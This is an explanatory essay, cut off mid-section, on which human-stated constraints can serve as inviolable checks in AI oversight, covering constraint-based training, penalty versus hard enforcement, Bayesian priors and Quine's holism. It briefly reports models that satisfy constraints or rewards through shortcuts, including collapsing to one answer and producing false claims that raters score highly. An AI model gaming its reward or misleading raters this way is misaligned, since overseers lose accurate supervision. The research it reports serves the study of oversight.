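# Which human-stated constraints may safely be treated as inviolable in AI oversight

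## What does it mean to supervise an AI with constraints instead of answers?

In machine learning, a constraint is a condition that a model's outputs must meet, stated without giving the correct output. "The height of a thrown ball over time traces a parabola" is a constraint. "The ball is 1.4 metres up in the third frame" is an answer. Constraints matter for the oversight of AI systems because people can often state what any right answer would have to look like, even on questions they could not answer themselves: it must not contradict itself, it must not create energy from nothing, it must fit the rules of chemistry or the definitions of a profession. Some of these conditions are safer to rely on than others. To treat a constraint as inviolable is to allow it no exceptions and to let no evidence revise it, which is a bet that the constraint holds everywhere the system will apply it. (Rules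 of conduct for AI systems, such as a ban on deceiving users, are a different matter, since they concern how a system should act and not what is true.)

### Training on answers, and where it runs out

The ordinary way to train a model is supervised learning. People collect examples, each of them an input x paired with the right output y, which practitioners call the label. A loss function puts a number on the gap between the model's output f(x) and the label, and training adjusts the model so as to make the total small:

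minimise Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The model learns what counts as right only from the labels, so if people label examples wrongly, training pushes it towards their mistakes. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that such models can imitate human errors and also produce false claims that human raters score highly.

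This problem is most serious where the model is already better than people at the task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) uses one such task, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. A language model reached about 80% accuracy when it learned from the true labels, but fell well short of that when it learned from the annotators' labels.

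Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at a given task. Researchers have proposed many protocols for it, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI company using one in production. In one proposal, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists who cannot check a whole answer supply labels of the form "not this one", which are already close to constraints.

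### A pillow, a parabola and no labels

The idea of dropping the answers altogether is about ten years old. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, a paper that first circulated in 2016, filmed a pillow flying across a webcam's field of view and set out to train a small neural network to report the pillow's height in each frame. Nobody told the network any heights. It had only the physics of free fall, which the paper writes as

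y = y₀ + v₀t + at²

where y₀ is the starting height, v₀ the starting speed, t the time, and a the known acceleration of −9.8 metres per second squared.

To turn this into a loss, take the network's five outputs for five successive frames, a tenth of a second apart. Subtract the acceleration term at² from each. If the outputs lie on the right kind of parabola, a straight line remains. Fit the best straight line, add the acceleration term back, and call the result ŷ. In symbols, with p for the list of at² values and A for a matrix that holds the times in one column and ones in the other,

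ŷ = p + A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(f(x) − p)

and the loss is Σ |ŷᵢ − f(x)ᵢ|, the total distance between the outputs and the nearest permitted parabola. No label appears anywhere in it. The network is graded against a curve that its own outputs determine.

On 25 tosses held out from training, the network's heights had a correlation of 90.1% with heights that the researchers had marked by hand. The correlation was 12.1% for random outputs and 94.5% for a network trained on labels, which had a slightly easier task because it did not have to allow for the pillow's distance from the camera. *Physics-informed Convolutional Neural Networks for Temperature Field Prediction of Heat Source Layout* (2021) later applied the approach to engineering, and reported that temperature predictions learned from physics alone were about as precise as those learned from 4,000 labelled examples.

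The network could not bring the loss to zero by outputting the same height for every frame. Subtracting the acceleration term would leave a curve, and with the paper's numbers the loss would be about 0.78. The network also sees only one frame at a time, so it can't use elapsed time to produce a fake parabola. The easiest way for it to lower the loss is to find the pillow.

### When the constraint is too weak

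The second task removes that protection. The network had to report the horizontal position of a man walking across the frame, and the constraint was that he walks at constant velocity, so his positions over time lie on a straight line. A network that outputs 7 for every image satisfies this constraint perfectly, because a constant also lies on a straight line, but it has learned nothing. Stewart and Ermon found that without a safeguard, training always ended in a constant output like this.

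They therefore added a reward for spread, the standard deviation of the outputs across a sequence. The network could then earn unlimited reward by scaling up its outputs, so they also added a penalty for outputs outside the range 0 to 10. With both terms, the correlation with the man's true position was 95.4%. A network trained with labels reached 80.5% because it overfitted the 11 walks in the data set. The evaluation somewhat inflated the 95.4% figure by first stretching and shifting the predictions to fit each walk as well as possible. Random noise averages 45% under the same treatment.

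The third task used a logical rule instead of physics. Each image contained up to four video-game characters, and Mario was present whenever Peach was. Two networks had to learn to detect Peach and Mario from the rule "Peach implies Mario" alone. Answering yes to both on every image satisfies the rule, so Stewart and Ermon added three terms, which rewarded answers that varied between images, that used the different permitted combinations, and that stayed the same when the image was flipped. These terms still allowed a wrong solution, in which the networks detected Peach correctly but reported Mario when both characters were present or both were absent. Stewart and Ermon ruled this out by making each network decide from one small region of the image. The networks then described the 128 test images correctly. Learning failed when any one of the three added terms was removed.

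A condition that every right answer meets may also admit many wrong ones, which someone has to find and exclude. The terms that exclude them are also constraints, with assumptions of their own. For example, the reward for spread depends on the assumption that the man moves. If he stands still, the right output is constant, and the loss penalizes it.

Newer systems can also satisfy their constraints without learning the right answer. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, describe a digit classifier that gets no labelled 6s, only the rule that an image that looks like a 9 when turned upside down is a 6. The classifier can satisfy this rule by never reporting a 9 for an upside-down image, and so never learn what a 6 looks like. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Physics-constrained indirect supervised learning*, trained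 a network to predict rock strength from borehole measurements. In 25 of 50 runs, it learned the mirror image of the true curve, which their loss function did not distinguish from the true curve. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such errors to symmetries in the constraints. If swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied, the rules do not determine which is which.

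Language models can also settle on a constant output. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers to mathematics problems. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the true answers, but with longer training it gave nearly the same final answer to every problem, which is one way to maximize that reward. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove that adding a term that forces variety but treats all answers alike can stop the model from abandoning the correct answer, but cannot overturn a wrong majority.

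### Hard constraints, soft constraints and flags

Once people have stated a constraint, they still have to decide what happens to an output that breaks it.

A hard constraint is one that no output can break, whatever the data show. For the pillow, this would mean building a network that can output only parabolas. In their 2016 preprint, Stewart and Ermon considered this and decided against it, partly because it would still have required labels. Their loss instead imposes a soft constraint, which penalizes violations during training but leaves them possible. A flag sends a violating output to a person for review without penalizing or blocking it. For example, a person would check the video if the reported heights strayed from a parabola.

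Whether a constraint is soft or hard makes a practical difference. Wen and colleagues had a language model label its own training data under simple conditions, such as that two different answers to one mathematics problem cannot both be correct. At first they only subtracted points for contradictions. Substantial inconsistencies remained, so they added a step that finds contradictory pairs and looks for a consistent relabelling. This moved the constraint part of the way from soft to hard.

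A soft constraint also protects against error less than its name suggests, because evidence can outweigh it only if the training includes such evidence. The pillow experiment had no labels to contradict the constraint, so the network would have fit a wrong parabola just as readily as the right one.

### Four kinds of constraint

Logical and mathematical consistency is the most general kind of constraint. For example, if answer A is better than answer B, then B is not better than A. Such constraints apply to any subject, but they rule out little. The five annotators in the blog experiment were perfectly consistent in this sense but still wrong 40% of the time.

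Under a conservation law, some quantity, such as the total energy of a closed system, stays fixed through every change. If a network's output shows a thrown pillow, left to itself, falling back into the thrower's hand faster than it left, the output is wrong.

An empirical regularity is a pattern found by observation that no deeper theory guarantees. For example, Chen and Zhang estimate the compressive strength of rock as 2.28 + 4.1089 times its stiffness. These numbers come from fitting a line to measurements, and another set of rocks may well give different ones. Yet the paper puts this formula under the heading "physical mechanism", together with one from the theory of elastic waves, so the heading a constraint appears under doesn't reliably show what kind of constraint it is.

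Conventions are definitions, standards or practices that a community adopts by decision. Two examples are the choice of which point counts as height zero and the choice to count upwards as positive. No video could show that the zero is in the wrong place, and Stewart and Ermon's network was free to put it anywhere. But an output that follows a different convention from the checker's will look like an error.

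A constraint's notation is a poor guide to what kind of constraint it is. "Peach implies Mario" looks like logic, but it describes how somebody generated a set of images, so new images could break it without contradiction.

### Three ways for a constraint to be wrong

A misspecified constraint excludes some correct outputs, which is the opposite of the weakness that allowed the constant output. Misspecification can happen in three ways.

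The constraint may be false, as in "Heavier objects fall faster, even in a vacuum." NASA says that without air, a beach ball falls with the same acceleration as an airliner.

Or the constraint may be true only within limits that nobody wrote down. These are its scope conditions, the circumstances in which it is meant to hold. For the law of free fall, NASA's *Free Falling Objects* lists several: gravity is the only force, the mass stays constant, and the object is not so small or so fast that relativity matters. Gravity also weakens with height, to about 90% of its surface value at an altitude of 200 miles. A pillow falling in a room does not strictly meet these conditions, because air resists it. The discrepancy evidently did little harm over half a second, but it would matter over a longer fall. NASA's *Falling Object with Air Resistance* explains that drag grows with the square of the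 speed until it balances the weight, after which the object falls at constant velocity. Its heights then lie on a straight line, and a network that reports them correctly gets the same loss, 0.78, as a network that outputs a constant.

Finally, a true constraint may be written as the wrong formula. This seems to have happened in Stewart and Ermon's paper. NASA gives the distance an object falls from rest as half the acceleration times the time squared, but the equation in the paper lacks the half. If the code matches the printed equation, a network that satisfies it outputs heights twice as large as the true ones in metres. The evaluation could not have caught this because it used correlation, which does not change when every number doubles.

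A false constraint has to be removed, a constraint with unstated limits needs those limits stated, and a badly encoded constraint needs its formula corrected. But all three problems look the same during training, because each produces a high loss on correct outputs.

The errors caused by a wrong constraint may do more damage than the same number of random labeling errors. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured the direction in which training moves a language model and then corrupted the correctness labels on its answers. Flipping up to 30% of the labels at random left the direction intact. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which selected the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Errors that share a rule add up instead of canceling as random errors do. The experiment did not involve constraints of the kind discussed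 here, but a constraint is a common rule, so its errors should tend to add up too. If the constraint is hard, no amount of contrary data can override it.

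## Can evidence overturn a constraint once it is built into training?

A soft constraint can be almost as hard to overturn as a hard one. For example, suppose a model has to output one number, y. In every observation y is 1, but the engineers wrongly believe that y must be 0, and they build this constraint into the system. They have four common ways to enforce it: a penalty in the loss, a Lagrange multiplier, a layer that makes violations impossible, and a filter on the finished outputs.

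### A penalty in the loss

The simplest method adds a penalty to the loss, so that training minimizes

(y − 1)² + λy²

The first term is the squared distance from the observation. The second is the squared violation of the constraint, multiplied by a weight λ that the engineers choose. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9 the output is 0.1, so the observation has moved the output a tenth of the way from the value the constraint requires to the true value.

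More observations should move the output further. If the loss sums the errors on n observations, it becomes n(y − 1)² + λy², which is smallest at y = n/(n + λ). The output approaches 1 as n grows, so the constraint is defeasible, meaning that it holds by default but strong enough evidence overturns it.

Training code, however, usually averages the errors instead of adding them. The average of a million identical errors is the same as a single error, so the loss is again (y − 1)² + λy² and the output stays at 0.1.

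| Observations, all equal to 1 | Output if the loss adds errors (λ = 9) | Output if the loss averages errors (λ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 81 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 891 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the averaged loss by n gives n(y − 1)² + nλy², which has the same minimum. The weight on the constraint, nλ, grows as fast as the data, so adding data doesn't reduce the constraint's influence. The same thing happens under a summed loss if the code adds the penalty once for every example. Engineers who know about the problem can avoid it by shrinking λ as the data set grows.

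The shape of the penalty also matters. Stewart and Ermon penalized the absolute distance from the nearest parabola, not the squared distance. In the one-number problem, this gives (y − 1)² + λ|y|, whose minimum is at 1 − λ/2 for weights below 2. For any weight of 2 or more, the minimum is exactly 0, which is the output a hard constraint would produce, even though the constraint is still formally soft.

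A neural network's loss is not convex, and the effect of a penalty can be abrupt. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example, which is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) below some limit between 0 and 1. If the penalty weight is below 1, the solution ignores the limit completely, and if it is above 1, the solution is x = 0, far inside the limit. No weight gives the right answer, which lies exactly on the limit. In a problem like this, contrary evidence has no effect until it outweighs the penalty, and then the constraint no longer affects the solution.

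### Lagrange multipliers

In the Lagrangian method, the training procedure adjusts the weight as it goes, raising it for as long as the model violates the constraint. For the one-number problem the loss is

(y − 1)² + μy

where μ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a given μ, the best output is 1 − μ/2. Start with μ = 0, so that the output is 1. This violates the constraint by 1, so add 1 to μ. The output falls to 0.5. Add 0.5 to μ, and the output falls to 0.25. The violation halves each time, until the output reaches 0 and the multiplier settles at 2.

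The contrary data have changed the multiplier but not the output. If the observations had been 5 instead of 1, the multiplier would have settled at 10. If they had agreed with the constraint, it would have stayed at 0. Its value is the rate at which the error on the data would fall if someone loosened the constraint slightly.

This gives people a way to notice a bad constraint. Fukasawa (2026), in *Lagrange multipliers in Maximum likelihood estimations and Least squares problems with Constraints*, shows that under an averaged loss the multipliers shrink towards zero in proportion to 1/√n if the constrained model describes the data correctly. For example, if the observations have random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and the constraint y = 0 is true, the multiplier will typically be around 0.2 with 100 observations and 0.02 with 10,000. If the true value of y is 1, the multiplier stays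 near 2. A multiplier that doesn't shrink therefore suggests that the constraint conflicts with the data, though the fault may lie in some other part of the model. Multipliers under a summed loss have to be interpreted differently, because they grow with √n even when the constraint is true.

Ramirez and colleagues mention a cruder warning sign, a multiplier that never stops growing, which often means that the model cannot satisfy the constraint. This sign would catch an impossible constraint but not a false one that the model can satisfy. In the example, the model can easily output 0, so the multiplier stabilizes.

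A single multiplier also can't show where a constraint fails. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) gives every data point its own multiplier. If a rule holds only within unwritten limits, the large multipliers should cluster on the cases outside those limits. This doesn't require unusual tools. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) describes the basic Lagrangian method as a dominant one in constrained deep learning, with negligible overhead. But someone has to look at the multipliers, since the training procedure uses them only to enforce the constraint.

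### Layers that make violations impossible

Engineers can also end a network with a projection layer, which replaces any output that breaks the constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) builds such a layer for convex constraints, where any point on a straight line between two permitted outputs is also permitted. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles curved constraints through a series of small corrections that bring the violation below a chosen tolerance. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for the equations of chemical processes. All three methods compute the training loss on the corrected output.

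In the one-number problem, the nearest permitted output is always 0, so the loss is always (0 − 1)² = 1. No change to the network's weights can lower it, so the network learns nothing from the observations.

With more than one output, the layer can also spread the error. Suppose a network reports the flow into a pipe and the flow out of it, under the constraint that the two are equal. The pipe has a leak, and the meters correctly read 3 and 2. The layer changes these to the nearest pair of equal numbers, 2.5 and 2.5, so both outputs are wrong. The network's raw outputs, before the correction, would not reliably reveal the leak either, because (3, 2), (2.5, 2.5) and even (10, −5) all project to the same point and therefore have the same loss.

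*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) studies this loss of information as an obstacle to training. Its alternative layer maps each raw output to a different point in the interior of the permitted region, which preserves the training signal. But the output still can't leave the region. If the constraint were y ≤ 0.5 and the observations were 1, the output would approach 0.5 but never pass it. For an equation such as "flow in equals flow out", the method can only produce pairs in which the two flows are equal, so it can't represent a leak.

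The remaining sign of trouble is that the error on the data stops falling, but noisy measurements or a network that is too small would have the same effect.

### A filter on outputs

A filter acts on a model's finished outputs and doesn't change its training. *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models* (Patel and Damiano, 2026) tests a filter that takes a model's 50 best candidate answers and returns the highest-scoring one that satisfies the constraint.

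With an output filter, the model can still learn from the data that y = 1, but the filter then discards that answer. The user is no better off than with a projection layer, but the mistake is much easier to undo, since removing the filter restores the right answer without retraining. If someone keeps the rejected answers, or the filter sends them to a person, they also provide a record of the conflict between the data and the constraint. The mistake is no longer so easy to undo if engineers later train a model on the filtered outputs, because the constraint then shapes what the new model learns.

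### Prior probabilities and Cromwell's rule

These results have a Bayesian interpretation. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives each possible value of y a probability before any data come in, and multiplies it by the probability of the data given that value. The most probable value of y maximizes this product and therefore minimizes its negative logarithm, which is a loss with two terms. The data term comes from the probability of the data, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior. In the example, the penalty 9y² corresponds to a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.24.

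An averaged loss doesn't correspond to any fixed prior. The bell curve narrows as observations are added, as though the engineers became more confident in their constraint each time an observation contradicted it. With 100 observations, its standard deviation is about 0.024, a tenth of what it was with one.

A hard constraint corresponds to a prior probability of zero for everything it forbids. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by a factor that depends on the evidence, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), the statistician Dennis Lindley considered this unreasonable and proposed that no possibility should start at zero. He named the requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who advised the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong.

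The difference between zero and a very small number is easy to underestimate. Suppose that an engineer puts the odds that a constraint fails in some situation at one to a million. Each new observation is ten times as probable if it fails as if it holds, so each one multiplies the odds by ten. After three observations the odds are one to a thousand, after six they are even, and after nine they are a thousand to one in favour of the exception. An engineer who started at zero would still be at zero. (The observations have to be independent. Six readings from one faulty sensor are worth little more than one.)

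The engineer with the one-in-a-million prior keeps her estimate very close to 0 for the first few observations, then moves it nearly all the way to 1. The quadratic penalty instead lets the estimate move a tenth of the distance immediately and, under an averaged loss, no further. It therefore allows stray errors to shift the estimate but prevents a consistent pattern from shifting it more, which is roughly the opposite of what one would want from a constraint that evidence can overturn.

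Lindley exempts logic from the rule against probabilities of zero and one. Once a long, accurate calculation has settled the millionth digit of π, every other digit should get a probability of zero. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, a page from a University of Cambridge programme on risk, also reserves zero and one for what logic can refute or prove. On that wording, a conservation law shouldn't get a probability of one, however well physicists have tested it.

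Lindley does allow people to act as though a very probable assumption were certain. If its probability is 1 − ε, treating it as certain changes any other probability by less than 2ε. For the engineer above, the bound is two in a million. But Lindley expects people to abandon the assumption if the data make it improbable, and a projection layer has no mechanism for doing so.

### How far off is the constrained answer?

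Patel and Damiano study models that infer a hidden sequence from noisy observations, and work out exactly how much a wrong hard constraint distorts the answer. For example, a model might use motion sensors to infer what a person did during the day, under a rule that activity A comes before activity B.

Let χ be the set of sequences that the written rule permits, and χ* the set that the true rule permits. Let μ be the probability that the model gives to a set of sequences after seeing the observations but before applying any rule. The distance between the answer under the written rule and the answer under the true one is then

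1 − μ(χ ∩ χ*) / max{μ(χ), μ(χ*)}

where χ ∩ χ* contains the sequences that both rules permit. The distance is the largest disagreement between the two answers about the probability of any event. It runs from 0, when they agree completely, to 1.

Suppose that A and B can come in either order, so that μ(χ*) = 1, but the model is trained on the false rule that A must come first. On an ordinary day, the sensors suggest that A came first, and the model gives 99% of its probability to sequences that start with A. The distance is 1 − 0.99/1 = 0.01, and the rule does almost no harm. On another day, the sensors suggest that B came first, and the model gives only 1% to those sequences. The distance is now 0.99, and the rule does severe harm. Because the harm depends on how strongly the evidence contradicts the rule, a long record of good results on ordinary days is little evidence that the rule is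 safe.

The theorem also bounds the error at any single step of the sequence. The bound is the probability that exactly one of the two rules permits a sequence, divided by the larger of the two rules' probabilities. If the written rule permits a sequence with probability 0.5, the true rule with probability 0.8, and both with probability 0.4, then the distance for whole sequences is exactly 0.5 and the bound for a single step is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This bound is loose, since the error at one step can't exceed the distance for whole sequences.

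Both results require each rule to have nonzero probability given the observations. They also require χ*, which nobody knows in practice. But μ(χ) is available. It is the probability that the unconstrained model assigns to the constraint being satisfied in the case at hand. A very low value is a reason to distrust either the model or the rule.

Patel and Damiano tested a fixed model on 150 artificial sequences while changing its rules. Under the correct rules, the model labelled 98.1% of positions correctly. Without the rules about order, it still labelled 98.0% correctly, and 99.3% of sequences were in a valid order. Swapping A and B in the rules reduced accuracy to 92.8%, and no sequence obeyed the true rules, although every one obeyed the rules the model had been given. When the rules contradicted each other, the model returned no answer in any of the 150 attempts, and this was the only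 case in which the output itself showed a problem with the rules. In this test, leaving out a true constraint did far less harm than imposing a false one.

### The case for hard enforcement

Those who favour hard constraints have good reasons. A penalty acts only during training and doesn't guarantee how the model will behave afterwards, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Goertzen and colleagues trained networks to steer a simulated vehicle around an obstacle and tested them from 100 starting positions. With a soft penalty, the objective being minimised was on average 25% above the optimum, compared with 1.4% for their hard-constrained network. The worst violation of the vehicle's equations of motion was 0.209 with the penalty and 0.058 with the hard constraint. Small violations can also add up. Iftakher and colleagues point out that engineers often chain models of a chemical plant's separate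 units, so an error in one passes into the next.

Hard constraints can also make training easier. Grontas and colleagues compared their projection layer with DC3, an earlier method that combines penalties with corrections to the output. Their network needed 50 passes through the training data, compared with DC3's default of 1,000, and solved the vast majority of test problems to within the required tolerance. They advise against training a network without the constraint and adding the layer afterwards, because this can give worse results. This counts against filters, whose main advantage is that they require no changes to training.

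Choosing a penalty weight is also difficult. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network in which at least half of the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. In another task, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The Lagrangian method hit it for 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid, with 84% accuracy. The penalty weight that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy.

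In nearly all of these comparisons, the constraint could not have been false. The experimenters had placed the obstacle themselves and written the equations that governed the vehicle's motion. A requirement that half the parameters be zero is a decision, so no observation could refute it. Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements and recommend penalties for preferences. They count the governing equations of a physical system among the requirements, but whether a given equation governs that system is a factual question that better optimization doesn't answer.

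Their argument about accountability does apply to factual constraints. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning. Relaxing a constraint with a stated level is a visible change, and other people can check and contest that level. This is also true when the constraint is false. Engineers who impose y = 0 outright have to write it down, so a colleague with contrary data can object. If they instead use an averaged loss with λ = 9, they get 90% of the same error and may believe that the data could have overruled them.

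## What does Quine's web of belief imply about fixed constraints?

When data conflict with a constraint, the constraint may be wrong, or something else may be. Astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's law of gravitation. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit they had calculated from the law. They kept the law, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. They also found that the point of Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun was shifting faster than they had calculated. Some looked for an unknown planet near the Sun, but there wasn't one. The discrepancy disappeared only when Einstein's general relativity replaced Newton's law.

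The two mismatches alone did not show which remedy was right. In *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism*, Verhaegh lists what the calculations depended on besides the law: the telescopes, the number of planets, the methods of measuring angles, distances and times, the observers' skill, and the mathematics. Any of these could have been at fault.

### The argument of "Two Dogmas"

Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) argues against the distinction between analytic and synthetic statements. An analytic statement is true because of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Pediatricians are doctors". The truth of a synthetic statement, such as "Pediatricians are rich", also depends on how the world is. If the distinction is sound, analytic statements would make ideal hard constraints, because no observation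 could count against them.

Quine argued that observations test groups of statements rather than single statements, a view philosophers call holism. For example, Newton's law of gravity predicts where Uranus will be tonight only when combined with claims about the masses, positions and number of the planets. If the prediction fails, that counts against the whole group of claims, which Quine called a "corporate body".

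It follows that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they are willing to change enough others, or even to dismiss the observation as a hallucination. Quine argued that no statement is immune to revision either, since any statement in the group might be the one to change. He cited a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up even a law of logic, the excluded middle ("p or not p"). He saw no difference in principle between that change and Einstein's replacement of Newton's theory.

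If people can hold on to any statement whatever happens, and can also give up any statement, then the supposed mark of analytic statements, that they hold whatever happens, doesn't distinguish them from other statements.

In 1951 Quine wrote that observations test the whole of science together. He later called this needlessly strong and spoke of chunks of theory just large enough to imply an observation. Verhaegh argues that Quine came to think the stronger claim uninteresting, but never false. The argument needs only the weaker claim, which few philosophers dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, even Rudolf Carnap, whose account of analyticity Quine was attacking, had accepted holism by 1934.

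### Minimum mutilation

Since logic doesn't determine which claim to give up, people need some other basis for choosing. Quine thought they tend to disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible, a policy he later named the maxim of minimum mutilation. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses will give up the belief that there are brick houses there rather than revise optics or arithmetic.

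The maxim explains why astronomers treated Newton's law as they did. Adding Neptune only lengthened the list of planets, while replacing the law would have meant rebuilding much of physics, so it made sense to try everything else first. But Quine also valued simplicity, and a new theory may be worth the disruption if the old one survives only with awkward exceptions.

Quine could not turn this advice into a procedure. In his last book, which Verhaegh quotes, he wrote that nobody had a general measure of conservatism or simplicity, or a scale for weighing one against the other. He saw no hope of a mechanical method for choosing the best hypothesis. An automatic check that always attributes a violation to the same cause is a mechanical method, and the attribution will sometimes be wrong.

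### What a violated check refutes

Take the leaking pipe again, where the meters correctly read 3 and 2 and a projection layer changed both readings to 2.5. The engineers' reason for expecting equal readings has four parts:

law ∧ scope ∧ measurement ∧ encoding → equal readings

The law is that water is neither created nor destroyed. The scope condition is that the pipe is full and has no leaks or branches. The measurement assumption is that the reported flows are the real ones, which requires sound meters and, if an AI system reports the flows, a correct output from the system. The encoding assumption is that the code expresses the law properly, for instance by comparing both flows in the same units. Unequal readings then imply only that at least one of the four is false:

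¬law ∨ ¬scope ∨ ¬measurement ∨ ¬encoding

Suppose that the reported flows are wrong in 1 case in 50, the pipe leaks in 1 case in 100, the encoding is wrong in 1 case in 200, and the law never fails. Suppose also that any of these faults makes the readings differ, and that two faults hardly ever coincide. When the readings differ, the cause is a wrong report in about 57% of cases, a leak in 29%, and an encoding error in 14%. So even though the law always holds, the equation in the code is wrong for that pipe in 43% of mismatches, which are the leaks and encoding errors combined.

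Conservation of mass may therefore deserve complete trust even when the line of code meant to express it does not. Engineers who make the code inviolable also fix the scope condition and the encoding, usually without having considered either. The projection layer then preserves the constraint by changing the meter readings, just as Quine thought people could always preserve one statement by changing others.

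### Central beliefs and rarely revised beliefs

Holism complicates choosing constraints by fixing the kinds of claim that people have revised least often, because the same low revision rate can have quite different causes.

People rarely give up laws of logic or plain observation reports, such as "the needle pointed to 3". Carlson (2015), in *Logic and the Structure of the Web of Belief*, argues that only the laws of logic are central in Quine's sense. People guard observation reports because theories would have no connection to experience without them, but they guard laws of logic because giving one up would disturb everything else. A belief can therefore be unlikely to be revised without being central.

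Generality alone does not make a law central to the web. Someone who gives up "all swans are white" can keep nearly all her beliefs about particular white swans. In Carlson's account, a law is central if people also depend on it elsewhere. People depend on logic in this way when they infer one claim from another and derive predictions from theories. Without those derivations, no observation could count for or against a theory.

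Newton's law of gravitation shows how misleading a count of revisions can be. By 1900 the law had stood for more than two centuries without revision. Astronomers had explained the discrepancy in Uranus's orbit by finding another planet, Neptune, which left the law intact. Mercury's orbit was evidence against the law, but astronomers had known about that discrepancy for decades and had not yet revised it. The law's perfect record was due partly to its accuracy and partly to astronomers' reasonable reluctance to blame it.

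A count of revised laws also leaves out most of what goes wrong in practice, such as leaks and mistaken units. For oversight, it would be more useful to count how often a constraint, as encoded and applied, rejects a correct output. That count would help locate the likely fault, as the rates for the pipe did.

A claim's centrality is how much else would have to change if the claim were false. Centrality is a reason not to abandon a claim over one odd reading, but it is also a reason to be cautious about hard enforcement, because an error in a claim that supports many others will spread further than an error in an isolated one.

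### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

The AGM model of belief revision, published in 1985 and named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, is a formal counterpart to minimum mutilation. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences and everything that follows from them. To accept new information that contradicts the set, the person first removes enough beliefs that the rest are consistent with it, then adds it.

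There are usually several ways to revise existing beliefs to fit a new one. In 1988 Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment" and giving up the least entrenched first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that one belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation.

An engineer might have these three beliefs about the pipe:

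- **Law:** in a sealed pipe, flow in equals flow out.
- **Seal:** this pipe is sealed.
- **Meters:** the meters show the true flows.

The engineer's beliefs Law, Meters and Seal together imply E, that the meters show equal readings. But the meters show 3 and 2, so she has to remove E. Suppose Law is her most entrenched belief, followed by Meters and then Seal. Under the AGM rule, she keeps a belief q only if "E or q" is more entrenched than E alone.

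For her, a leak is the least surprising way for E to be false, so E is only as entrenched as Seal. "E or Law" is false only if the readings differ and the law fails. That would surprise her much more than unequal readings alone, so she keeps Law, and she keeps Meters for the same reason. "E or Seal" is false if the readings differ and the pipe leaks, which is no more surprising than unequal readings alone, so she gives up Seal. Her remaining beliefs and the new readings together imply that the pipe leaks.

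If she had ranked Meters lowest, the same readings would have led her to conclude that a meter was faulty. The rule keeps her beliefs consistent, but her conclusion depends on a ranking she has to supply herself.

Entrenchment resembles centrality more than a record of past revisions, because it concerns how useful a belief is. It also fits the swan example, because a belief can't be more entrenched than another belief it implies. A general law is therefore never more entrenched than its instances, and a person can give up the law and keep the instances.

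In the standard model, only logical truths have the highest rank, and a person can give up any other belief. This matches Lindley's view that only logical truths should have a probability of one. Makinson's 1997 alternative, screened revision, is close to a hard constraint because it protects a core set of beliefs from any change and rejects new information that contradicts them.

The effect of screened revision depends on what is in the core. If the engineer protects only Law, she can still discover the leak. If she protects "flow in equals flow out in this pipe", she has to blame the meters whenever the readings differ and reject a plumber's report that the flows really are different. The projection layer protects the equation for this pipe, so it has the same problem.

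### Objections and replies

Adolf Grünbaum argued in 1962 that Quine's thesis is either false or trivial. Suppose that a hypothesis and some background assumptions together imply an observation that does not occur. To keep the hypothesis, a scientist needs different assumptions that, together with it, imply what she saw. Such assumptions may not exist. She can always produce some by changing the meanings of words, but then she keeps only the sentence, not the claim it originally made. For instance, she can go on asserting that ordinary buttermilk is highly toxic if she uses "buttermilk" to mean arsenic.

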